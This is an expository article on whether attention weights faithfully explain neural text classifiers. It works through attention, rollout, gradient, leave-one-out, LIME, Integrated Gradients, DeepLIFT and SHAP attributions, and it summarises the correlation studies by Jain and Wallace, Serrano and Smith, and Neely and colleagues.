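# Disagreement among attribution methods and the case against attention as explanation

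## Attention weights, attribution scores and the claim in dispute

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process text. It takes a weighted average of the network's internal vectors, one for each position in the text. The weights in this average are called attention weights, and they are non-negative and add up to one. Since every word gets a weight, researchers have often displayed the weights to indicate which words mattered to a prediction. An attribution method also scores each token (a word or piece of a word) for its importance to a single prediction, but it computes the score differently, for instance by deleting the token and measuring how much the output changes. In 2019, a comparison of attention weights with attribution scores started a long argument over whether the weights explain what a model does.

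### From a review to a heatmap

Given the four-word movie review "a waste of time", a sentiment classifier outputs the probability that the review is positive. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one token at a time and updates a running summary as it goes. A bidirectional LSTM makes two passes, one from each end, so at every position $t$ it has a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, which holds information about the token at that position and potentially about every other token in the review.

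Attention turns the four hidden states into a single vector. A small learned function first gives each state a score. In the common "additive" version, with learned parameters $v$ and $W$, the score is

$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t).$$

(In question answering the score also depends on a vector that encodes the question.) The softmax function then converts the scores into weights, and the weights produce a weighted sum of the hidden states:

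$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

A final layer computes the prediction from $h_\alpha$ alone.

Suppose the scores are 0 for "a", 3 for "waste", −1 for "of" and 1 for "time". Their exponentials are about 1, 20.1, 0.37 and 2.7, and dividing each by the total of 24.2 gives weights of 0.04, 0.83, 0.02 and 0.11. So "waste" has a weight of 0.83 in the vector that reaches the final layer. Shading each word by its weight produces a heatmap with one dark word, which is also the word a person would have picked.

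The weights look like an explanation because they are part of the computation that produced the prediction, take no extra computation to obtain, and add up to one, like shares of responsibility. Jain and Wallace open with a real example, a long negative review in which the heatmap singles out "waste" and the model's output is 0.01, close to certainty that the review is negative. They also quote a sentence that they took to sum up the common view, from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), which says that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". The original sentence goes on to restrict the claim, at least to tasks where parts of the output line up with parts of the input, such as translation, and sentiment classification is not such a task.

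The heatmap also displays the weight of 0.83 on the word "waste", although that weight belongs to the hidden state at the word's position. The hidden state at "time" may carry a good deal of information about "waste", and the state at "waste" may carry information about its neighbors. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already warned in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that attention weights give an incomplete picture, because in an LSTM with attention a token can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state.

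### Transformers and attention rollout

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has many sets of attention weights. Every layer updates the vector at every position by attention over the other positions, and each layer has several attention heads, which operate in parallel with separate weights. For *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads, which produces 48 square tables of weights for one sentence. Displaying only the last layer does not solve the problem, because by then each vector mixes information from many tokens, and a large weight on the fifth position is no longer a weight on the fifth word.

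Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout as a way to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer $l$, average the heads into one matrix $\bar{W}^{(l)}$. A transformer layer also has a residual connection, meaning that it adds its input to its output, and rollout accounts for this by mixing in the identity matrix $I$. Multiplying the layers together gives the scores:

$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{W}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}.$$

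The entry $R_{ij}$ is the score of input token $j$ for position $i$ in the top layer. In a classifier, the relevant row is usually the one for a special classification token. The model adds this token to the text and computes its prediction from the token's final vector.

A model with two tokens and two layers illustrates the multiplication. Suppose that in the second layer the first position gives weight 0.4 to itself and 0.6 to the second position. Averaging with the identity matrix changes these weights to 0.7 and 0.3. In the first layer, let the adjusted weights be 0.7 and 0.3 for the first position, and 0.4 and 0.6 for the second. The rollout score of the first token is then $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.61$, and that of the second is 0.39. Rollout therefore ranks the first token higher, although the raw weights of the last layer favor the second.

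Rollout is a rough method, as Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged. It treats the mixing of tokens as linear, averages over heads that may do different things, and leaves out everything else a layer computes. They also cautioned that in models where each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in text generators, the scores will be biased toward the first tokens unless they are corrected. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a summary of what attention passes along, not as a record of how the hidden states actually change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also ignores which class the model predicts, so the scores for "why negative?" and "why not positive?" are identical.

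### Scores from gradients and from missing words

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for a text $x$, such as its probability for "negative", and let $x_i$ be the input at position $i$. Each $x_i$ is an embedding, a vector of perhaps 300 numbers that represents the token. A method that scores each number separately must therefore combine those scores, for example by summing them, to get one score per token.

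The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the input at position $i$ changes by a tiny amount:

$$g_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the input itself, which estimates how much the output owes to the embedding being what it is instead of zero:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Jain and Wallace call their measure a gradient, while Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, describe the same measure as input times gradient. Both descriptions are defensible because Jain and Wallace differentiate with respect to a vector that has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. By the chain rule, that derivative equals the inner product of the token's embedding with the gradient at the embedding. Jain and Wallace then take the absolute value.

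Leave-one-out is the most direct of the measures. It scores a token by how much the output changes when that token is missing:

$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the text without token $i$. The details vary from paper to paper. Li and colleagues record the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and their scores can be negative, which marks words that the model would do better without. Jain and Wallace take half the sum of the absolute differences between the two output distributions, so a word that pushed toward the verdict and a word that pushed against it can receive the same score. Abnar and Zuidema do not delete the token at all but put an "unknown word" marker in its place.

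LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes many words at once. The review "a waste of time" has 16 versions, counting the full text and the empty one, in which each word is either present or missing. A long review has far too many, so LIME draws a random sample, runs the model on each version $z$, and fits a linear model to the outputs:

$$w = \arg\min_w \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2 + \Omega(w).$$

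Here $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which words are present, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to versions close to the original text, and $\Omega$ limits how many words can have a nonzero coefficient. A word's LIME score is its coefficient $w_i$ in a simple model that imitates the real one on texts similar to the original.

### Scores against a reference input

A gradient can be zero even when the input affects the output, and the next two methods exist largely because of this problem. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though the input is the reason the output is 1 rather than 0. Comparing the input with a reference input $x'$, an "empty" input that stands for the absence of any signal, avoids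 this problem.

Integrated Gradients, their own method, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the reference to the actual input and multiplies the result by the distance traveled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + a(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The score is therefore $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the full difference. The scores always sum to this difference, $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough.

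DeepLIFT reaches the same total by a different route. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on the actual input and on the reference, and note for every neuron how much its activation differs between the two. A single backward pass then distributes the difference in output over the inputs:

$$C_i = m_i\,(x_i - x'_i), \qquad \sum_i C_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

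The multiplier $m_i$ is used like a derivative but is computed from finite differences. In the simplest rule, a nonlinear unit's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, and multipliers combine from layer to layer much as derivatives do. The backward pass thus divides the difference between the output and the reference output among the tokens, and a token's DeepLIFT score is its share. On the toy function above, the score is 1, the same as for Integrated Gradients.

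### The Shapley value and its approximations

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. For a text of $n$ tokens, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

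where $N$ is the set of all the tokens. In words, it is the average change in output when the token joins the text, taken over every order in which the tokens could arrive.

Suppose the output is 0.50 with neither "waste" nor "time" present, 0.90 with "waste" alone, 0.60 with "time" alone and 0.95 with both. Adding "waste" first raises the output by 0.40, and adding it second raises it by 0.35, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. For "time" the increases are 0.10 and 0.05, which average 0.075. The two Shapley values sum to 0.45, the total increase from 0.50 to 0.95. Leave-one-out counts only the increase from adding each word last, so it would give 0.35 for "waste" and 0.05 for "time".

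Lundberg and Lee (2017) made this the center of a general theory in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that LIME and DeepLIFT both approximate a prediction by a constant plus one term per feature. Once the meaning of "missing" is settled, Shapley values are the only explanations of that form that meet three conditions: the terms add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Their SHAP values are Shapley values in which $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the features in $S$.

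The trouble is cost, since an exact calculation needs the output for all $2^n$ sets of tokens. Two approximations matter for the later comparisons. Grad-SHAP is Integrated Gradients averaged over references drawn at random from some distribution $D$:

$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{Grad}} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; a \sim U[0,1]}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + a(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

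Deep-SHAP does the same for DeepLIFT. It averages the DeepLIFT scores over several references, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it:

$$\phi_i^{\mathrm{Deep}} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[C_i(x, x')\bigr].$$

With only one reference to average over, Grad-SHAP reduces to Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP reduces to DeepLIFT. Neely and colleagues credit both approximations to Lundberg and Lee, whose list includes Deep SHAP but not Grad-SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) connects Grad-SHAP to later work on averaging Integrated Gradients over the training data.

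Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP all need a reference input. Image models can use a black image, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros for text, though they concede that it corresponds to no valid text. Neely and colleagues use the padding token, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length. Gradient times input implicitly uses zero as its reference, as Shrikumar and colleagues note, so the user doesn't choose one. The plain gradient has no reference, which they consider a weakness because it describes the model only very close to one input. Leave-one-out, LIME and the Shapley value can work without a complete reference text, but each needs a rule for how to handle the position of a missing word.

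### Faithful, plausible, and in the same order

Comparing so many scores requires a standard for judging them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating two standards. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system would make better decisions, because the more plausible highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its answers.

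The heatmap's dark shading on "waste" is plausible because a reader would choose the same word. Whether it is faithful is a separate question, which people cannot answer by inspecting the heatmap. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere.

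That leaves indirect tests, and the one at issue here is to check whether two methods put the words in the same order. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau. Take every pair of tokens, count the pairs that both rankings order alike ($C$) and the pairs that they order oppositely ($D$), and divide the difference by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The attention weights in the example rank the tokens "waste", "time", "a", "of". Suppose leave-one-out ranks them "time", "waste", "of", "a". Of the six pairs of tokens, the rankings disagree on two ("waste" and "time", "a" and "of") and agree on four, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and rankings that agree on half the pairs give 0.

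Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights were faithful explanations, they should correlate with other measures of word importance. In their LSTM classifiers, attention correlated only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out. From this and a second experiment, in which they altered the weights directly, they concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations, although they did not regard the other measures as ground truth. Neely and colleagues called the correlation argument "agreement as evaluation", and in 2022 they reported that the other attribution methods also correlate weakly with one another, especially on a transformer. If weak correlation counts against attention, it would also count against LIME and Integrated Gradients.

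## The 2019 test: correlating attention with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace devote one section of their paper to the correlation experiment. In other sections, they shuffle the attention weights or search for very different weights that barely change the prediction. Researchers later had a long dispute over whether faithful weights should correlate with gradients and leave-one-out. The details of the measurement bear on that dispute, as does a control comparison that later accounts often leave out.

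### Models and texts

Seven of the datasets are for binary classification. Two of these cover sentiment, in single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and in full IMDB reviews. The others are tweets that may mention an adverse drug reaction, hockey and baseball posts from 20 Newsgroups, world and business stories from AG News, and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one labeled for diabetes and one for acute or chronic anemia. The paper also covers question answering, on CNN articles and on three tasks from bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories. In the last dataset, SNLI, the model must predict whether the first sentence of a pair (the premise) entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Here attention is computed over the words of the premise. The average text length ranges from 8 tokens for the easiest bAbI task to 2,188 for the anemia summaries.

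On each dataset, Jain and Wallace compared two encoders, the parts of the network that turn tokens into hidden states. One was the bidirectional LSTM. The other, which they call "average", passes each embedding through a single linear layer and sets negative results to zero, so each hidden state depends only on the token at its position. Both use the same attention mechanism, but with the "average" encoder, a weight on the fifth hidden state is a weight on the fifth word alone. This encoder did about as well as the LSTM at classification and much worse at question answering.

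### From one text to two correlations

For each text in the test set, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the trained model and record the attention weights $\alpha$ and the output $y$.
2. Compute a gradient score $g_t$ for every token, with the attention weights held at $\alpha$.
3. Compute Kendall's tau between $\alpha$ and $g$. Call it $\tau_g$.
4. Delete each token in turn, rerun the model on the shortened text and record how far the output distribution moves.
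5. Compute Kendall's tau between $\alpha$ and these changes. Call it $\tau_{loo}$.

Because the model receives each word as a vector with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary, the gradient score is the absolute value of gradient times input. With $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$, it is

$$g_t = \left|\, e_t \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial e_t} \right|.$$

If a token's embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.3), their inner product is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the token scores 0.1, whereas the gradient's length is about 0.32. The score measures how much the output responds when the embedding gets slightly longer without changing direction. A token whose embedding is at right angles to the gradient therefore scores zero, however large the gradient is. Taking the absolute value discards the sign of the effect, which makes sense in a comparison with attention weights, since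 those cannot be negative.

### Holding attention fixed

Changing a word in an LSTM with attention affects the output in two ways. It changes the hidden states, and it changes the weights that the model gives them. If $\theta$ is the weight vector of the final layer, the score before the output function is $z = \theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_i} \;+\; \sum_t (\theta \cdot h_t)\, \frac{\partial \alpha_t}{\partial x_i}.$$

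Jain and Wallace cut the calculation at the attention module, which drops the second sum. Their appendix explains that they wanted to know how much the output changes when a word changes slightly but its attention weight stays fixed at the value shown in the heatmap. That is a coherent question, because a heatmap shows one fixed set of weights.

The choice could also lower the correlation. Suppose that "waste" matters mostly because its presence draws weight to its own position and away from neutral words. All of that influence runs through the second sum, so the cut would leave "waste" with a small gradient score despite its large weight and large real effect on the output. The choice also tends to raise the correlation, since every term that remains in the first sum has an attention weight as a factor. It is hard to say in the abstract which effect is larger.

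Leave-one-out avoids this problem because deleting a word and rerunning the model recomputes the attention weights along with everything else. Jain and Wallace note in a footnote that the leave-one-out results don't have this complication and are comparable to the gradient results. On the two review datasets, the correlations are slightly lower for leave-one-out (0.30 to 0.34) than for gradients (0.37 to 0.40). So holding attention fixed may have shifted individual numbers, but it cannot be the main reason agreement was weak.

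### The correlations

The figures below come from the revised paper that Jain and Wallace posted after the conference, and they differ somewhat from those first published. Each is a mean over test texts. Where the paper reports classes separately, the table gives the range across classes.

| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Share of texts significant | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder |
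|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 46–57% | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |
| SST | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 58–59% | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 81–93% | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 31–48% | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.37 | 99–100% | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.20 | 99% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
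| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 100% | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 100% | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that two rankings order 70% of token pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.1 means 55%; chance would give 50%. Attention in the LSTM models therefore matches the gradient ranking better than chance, though only slightly on 20 Newsgroups. With the averaging encoder, the correlations range from 0.48 to 0.84. Even its lowest correlation, on CNN, is higher than the LSTM's highest, on Diabetes.

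The column on significance invites a misreading. For nearly every discharge summary the correlation is statistically significant, while for SST sentences that holds only about 59% of the time, yet the average correlations are nearly the same. The difference is one of length. If the two rankings of $n$ tokens had nothing to do with each other, tau would scatter around zero with a standard deviation of

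$$\sigma_\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}} \approx \frac{2}{3\sqrt{n}}.$$

To be significant at the usual 5% level, tau has to be about twice that far from zero. The threshold is roughly 0.33 for a sentence of 19 tokens and roughly 0.03 for a discharge summary of 1,858 tokens. On a long document, tau can therefore be significant even when the rankings barely agree.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the gradient test on longer documents. They used hospital notes with average lengths of about 2,600 to 3,900 tokens, for tasks such as predicting whether a patient would return to intensive care. Every correlation was statistically significant, but the means for the LSTM were only 0.24 to 0.49, while those for an averaging encoder were 0.55 to 0.89.

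An independent reproduction also supported the basic result. Neely and Schouten (2020), in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*, wrote new code for the SST and IMDB experiments and got lower correlations than the original, 0.19 to 0.32 for gradients and 0.17 to 0.25 for leave-one-out. The nontrivial gap between the two sets of results is a reason not to read much into the second decimal place.

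Some of the datasets may be poor tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, trained the same LSTM models with attention frozen at equal weights for every position. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. If a model does about as well without learned attention weights, there is little reason to look to them for an explanation, so Wiegreffe and Pinter set both datasets aside. Excluding these datasets removes the most striking entry in the table, the 0.1 correlation for 20 Newsgroups, but doesn't account for the other low correlations. AG News had typical correlations of 0.35 to 0.42 even though its learned weights were just as dispensable. On Diabetes, where equal weights lowered F1 the most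 (from 0.775 to 0.706), the correlations were still only 0.38 to 0.47.

### The control comparison

A tau of 0.4 is hard to judge on its own. Any two measures of word importance might agree about that well, in which case the result would not be specific to attention. To check, Jain and Wallace correlated gradients with leave-one-out on the same LSTM models and texts. Except on SNLI, these two agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either. On average, their correlation was more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the correlation between attention and gradients.

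In *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint retrospective by one author from each side of the dispute, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) recall that Wiegreffe and Pinter first responded with a blog post that criticized, among other things, the lack of baselines. Jain's reply addressed whether gradients and leave-one-out correlate with each other. The revised paper then plotted the differences for each dataset.

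The average correlation between attention and gradients is about 0.34 across all the results. The correlation between gradients and leave-one-out is about 0.25 higher, or near 0.6. At that level, two rankings order about 80% of pairs the same way, so gradients agree clearly better with leave-one-out than with attention, though still far from perfectly.

Gradient times input and leave-one-out can also be expected to agree, because gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking a token's embedding to zero, which is closely related to deleting the token. Their agreement works as a control, since it shows that weak correlation was not inevitable on these models. It is weaker as independent confirmation that either measure has found the words that matter.

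The averaging encoder provides a second point of comparison, and in its case one can work out why attention does well. Delete token $i$. No other hidden state changes, because each depends only on its own token, and the remaining weights simply scale up to fill the gap. The weighted average that reaches the final layer therefore moves by

$$h_\alpha^{(-i)} - h_\alpha = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,\bigl(h_\alpha - h_i\bigr).$$

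The token's attention weight multiplies the whole effect, so a token with a large weight will have a large leave-one-out score unless its hidden state is close to the average or differs from it in a way that the final layer ignores. Some correlation is therefore built into the arithmetic, which helps explain why Jain and Wallace found the correlation with leave-one-out to be about 0.375 higher for this encoder than for the LSTM. In an LSTM, deleting a word also changes the hidden states at other positions, so the formula fails. The contrast suggests that the weaker correlation comes from the encoder, because the positions no longer correspond cleanly to words by the time attention assigns its weights.

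Jain and Wallace conceded that many unimportant tokens might add noise to Kendall's tau and lower it. But they argued that noise alone would not explain why the correlation is so much higher for the averaging encoder, or between gradients and leave-one-out.

### The argument in numbered form

The paper never sets out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the correlation half of it comes to this:

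1. If attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, they rank the input tokens much as sound measures of token importance rank them.
2. Gradients and leave-one-out are sound measures of token importance, or at least sound enough to serve as a check.
3. In models with a BiLSTM encoder, attention weights correlate only weakly with both measures.
4. Therefore attention weights in these models do not faithfully explain predictions.

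Premise 3 is the experimental result. The control comparison supports premise 2, since its two measures would be unlikely to agree as well as they did if they had nothing real in common. It also counters the objection that rank correlations on text are normally this low.

Jain and Wallace were careful about both of the other premises. They wrote that they did not intend gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and that such measures have a clear meaning in terms of the model but can be hard for people to interpret when the model is nonlinear. They also called it "an admittedly subjective question" how strong a correlation should be before anyone relies on attention as an explanation. Premise 1 depends on that threshold, because "much as" could mean a tau of 0.5 or a tau of 0.9. In their discussion, they concluded from the correlations that consistently poor agreement with several measures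 should make practitioners hesitate, which is a weaker claim than line 4 and much weaker than their title. They limited the finding to the few attention mechanisms they had tried, mainly on recurrent encoders, and left translation and similar tasks to others.

In the best-known reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that gradients and leave-one-out correlate well with each other and called the correlation experiments convincing. They criticized the experiments with altered weights instead. Doubts about whether line 4 follows became more persuasive only when other researchers brought in more attribution methods.

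### Intervening on the weights

Another way to test attention is to change the weights and observe the effect, which doesn't require trusting another importance measure in advance. Serrano and Smith (2019) did this independently and at about the same time in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They set a lower bar than Jain and Wallace, asking whether attention identifies the important hidden states (the vectors it directly weights) rather than the important words.

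Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted ratings for reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models computed attention over all the words of a text. Others were hierarchical, combining words into sentence vectors and then combining those vectors with a final attention layer. To test a hidden state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and reran the classification layer. In the review "a waste of time", removing "waste" raises the weight of "time" from 0.11 to about 0.65. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would shrink toward zero in a way that never occurred in training.

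Attention did fairly well in tests that removed one weight at a time. Removing the item with the highest weight almost always changed the output distribution more than removing a random item, and in the exceptions the two items usually had similar weights. But many of the differences in effect were tiny, even when the weights were 0.4 apart. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the predicted class for between 84% and 90% of test documents.

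Serrano and Smith then removed items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A ranking that puts the important items first should change the prediction after few removals. They compared four rankings: random order, the size of the attention weights, the gradient of the model's confidence in its decision with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. This gradient measures sensitivity to the attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed and measured sensitivity to the words.

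Removing items in order of attention often changed the decision with fewer removals than random order, but ranking them by gradient clearly did better. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. In ten of those models, it was sooner on more than half of all texts. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often did slightly better than the gradient alone.

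The linear final layer helps explain this. A hidden state $h_i$ adds $\alpha_i\,(w_c \cdot h_i)$ to the score for class $c$, where $w_c$ is that class's weight vector, so the attention weight is only one of two factors. A state with an attention weight of 0.5 and an inner product of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the score, while a state with a weight of 0.2 and an inner product of 2 adds 0.4. Attention ranks the first state higher, although the second contributes eight times as much. The gradient also depends on the inner products, so it carries information about the decision that the attention weights alone lack.

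In models with recurrent encoders and attention over all the words, the decision often changed only after a very large share of the items had been removed, whichever ranking was used. Serrano and Smith suspected that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states. Their results with other encoders fit that explanation. Decisions changed after fewer removals when the encoder combined each word only with its near neighbors, and after far fewer when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention ranking did at least as well as the gradient ranking. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with their averaging encoder, but Serrano and Smith's experiment doesn't depend on correlations between methods.

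Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, and they restricted the finding to text classification, where a change in the predicted class is meaningful. Neely and Schouten raised a more basic objection, which they took from Wiegreffe and Pinter's case against altered weights. The model learned its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so editing the weights after training tests a combination that the model would never produce. This objection is fair for the absolute numbers, particularly after dozens of removals. It applies less to the contrast between encoders, because the models without an encoder were edited in the same way and their attention rankings remained reliable.

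## How well the other attribution methods agree with one another

Jain and Wallace's control comparison covered only gradients and leave-one-out, mostly on recurrent networks. These two measures are closely related mathematically, so their agreement did not establish whether attribution methods in general agree, or whether they would still agree on a transformer. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) examined both questions in *Order in the Court*, using five newer methods. Their extended 2022 version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, reports the same correlations and adds the standard deviations.

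### Five methods, two models, five datasets

The five methods are LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. Neely and colleagues used the implementations in Captum, a public code library, so the scores are the ones an ordinary user would get. LIME fitted its linear model to 1,000 masked versions of each text.

One of the two models is the bidirectional LSTM with additive attention that Jain and Wallace had used. The other is DistilBERT, a version of the pretrained transformer BERT reduced to about 67 million parameters, which Neely and colleagues trained further on each task. A token's attention score is its raw attention weight in the LSTM and its attention rollout score for the classification token in DistilBERT.

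Two of the datasets consist of single texts, sentences from movie reviews in SST-2 and full reviews in IMDb. The experiment excludes IMDb reviews longer than 240 tokens, about a fifth of that dataset, to save computation. The other three datasets consist of pairs. In SNLI and MultiNLI the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora Question Pairs, whether two questions are duplicates.

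For each dataset, Neely and colleagues trained three copies of each model from different random seeds and drew 500 test texts at random for each copy. They ran every method on every text, computed Kendall's tau over all the tokens for each pair of methods, and averaged the results.

Neely and colleagues excluded two pairs from their averages, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because a high correlation within these pairs mostly reflects shared code. That leaves eight pairs among the five methods, plus five pairs that each compare one method with attention.

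The omitted pairs still give a rough ceiling on how much agreement to expect. Averaged over the datasets, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP correlate at 0.82 on the LSTM but only 0.48 on DistilBERT, and DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP correlate at 0.71 on the LSTM and 0.52 on DistilBERT. Since even nearly identical calculations reach only about 0.5 on DistilBERT, some of the disagreement there is probably noise in the scores, and it would be unreasonable to expect methods with less in common to agree much more.

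### Attention is the outlier on one model only

The bottom row of the table gives the averages Neely and colleagues report. The rows above it give averages for each dataset, calculated in the same way from their published correlations.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, the five methods with one another | BiLSTM, the five methods with attention | DistilBERT, the five methods with one another | DistilBERT, the five methods with attention |
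|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| SST-2 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MultiNLI | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Quora | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| All five | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The 2019 result holds on the recurrent model, an LSTM. Any two of the five methods typically order about 71% of token pairs the same way, while attention and any one of the five typically agree on 59%. The gap in tau is 0.25, which happens to be about the size of the gap Jain and Wallace found between their control and the correlation of attention with gradients. Someone with only the LSTM results could reasonably say that the other methods share something that attention lacks.

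On DistilBERT, the other methods no longer agree with one another more than they agree with attention. Their correlation with attention is about the same as on the recurrent network (0.17 instead of 0.18), but their correlation with one another falls from 0.43 to 0.11. Any two of them order about 55% of token pairs the same way, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Weak correlation with the other methods therefore looks like a fault of attention only on the recurrent network, where those methods agree better with one another.

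I would not make much of attention's small lead on DistilBERT, since it depends on which pairs count.

With the two related pairs included, the average correlation among the other methods rises to about 0.19, slightly above attention's 0.17. Either way, attention agrees with the other methods about as well as they agree with one another. Excluding Deep-SHAP, attention rollout gives the ranking closest to DeepLIFT's on DistilBERT for all five datasets. Its average correlation with DeepLIFT is 0.22, compared with 0.12 for Grad-SHAP, 0.11 for Integrated Gradients and 0.08 for LIME.

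The experiment does not isolate the cause of the drop. DistilBERT differs from the LSTM in architecture, depth and pretraining. It also splits rare words into pieces, and its attention scores come from rollout instead of raw weights. Neely and colleagues did not include plain gradients or leave-one-out, so they tested the idea behind the 2019 control on a transformer, but with different measures.

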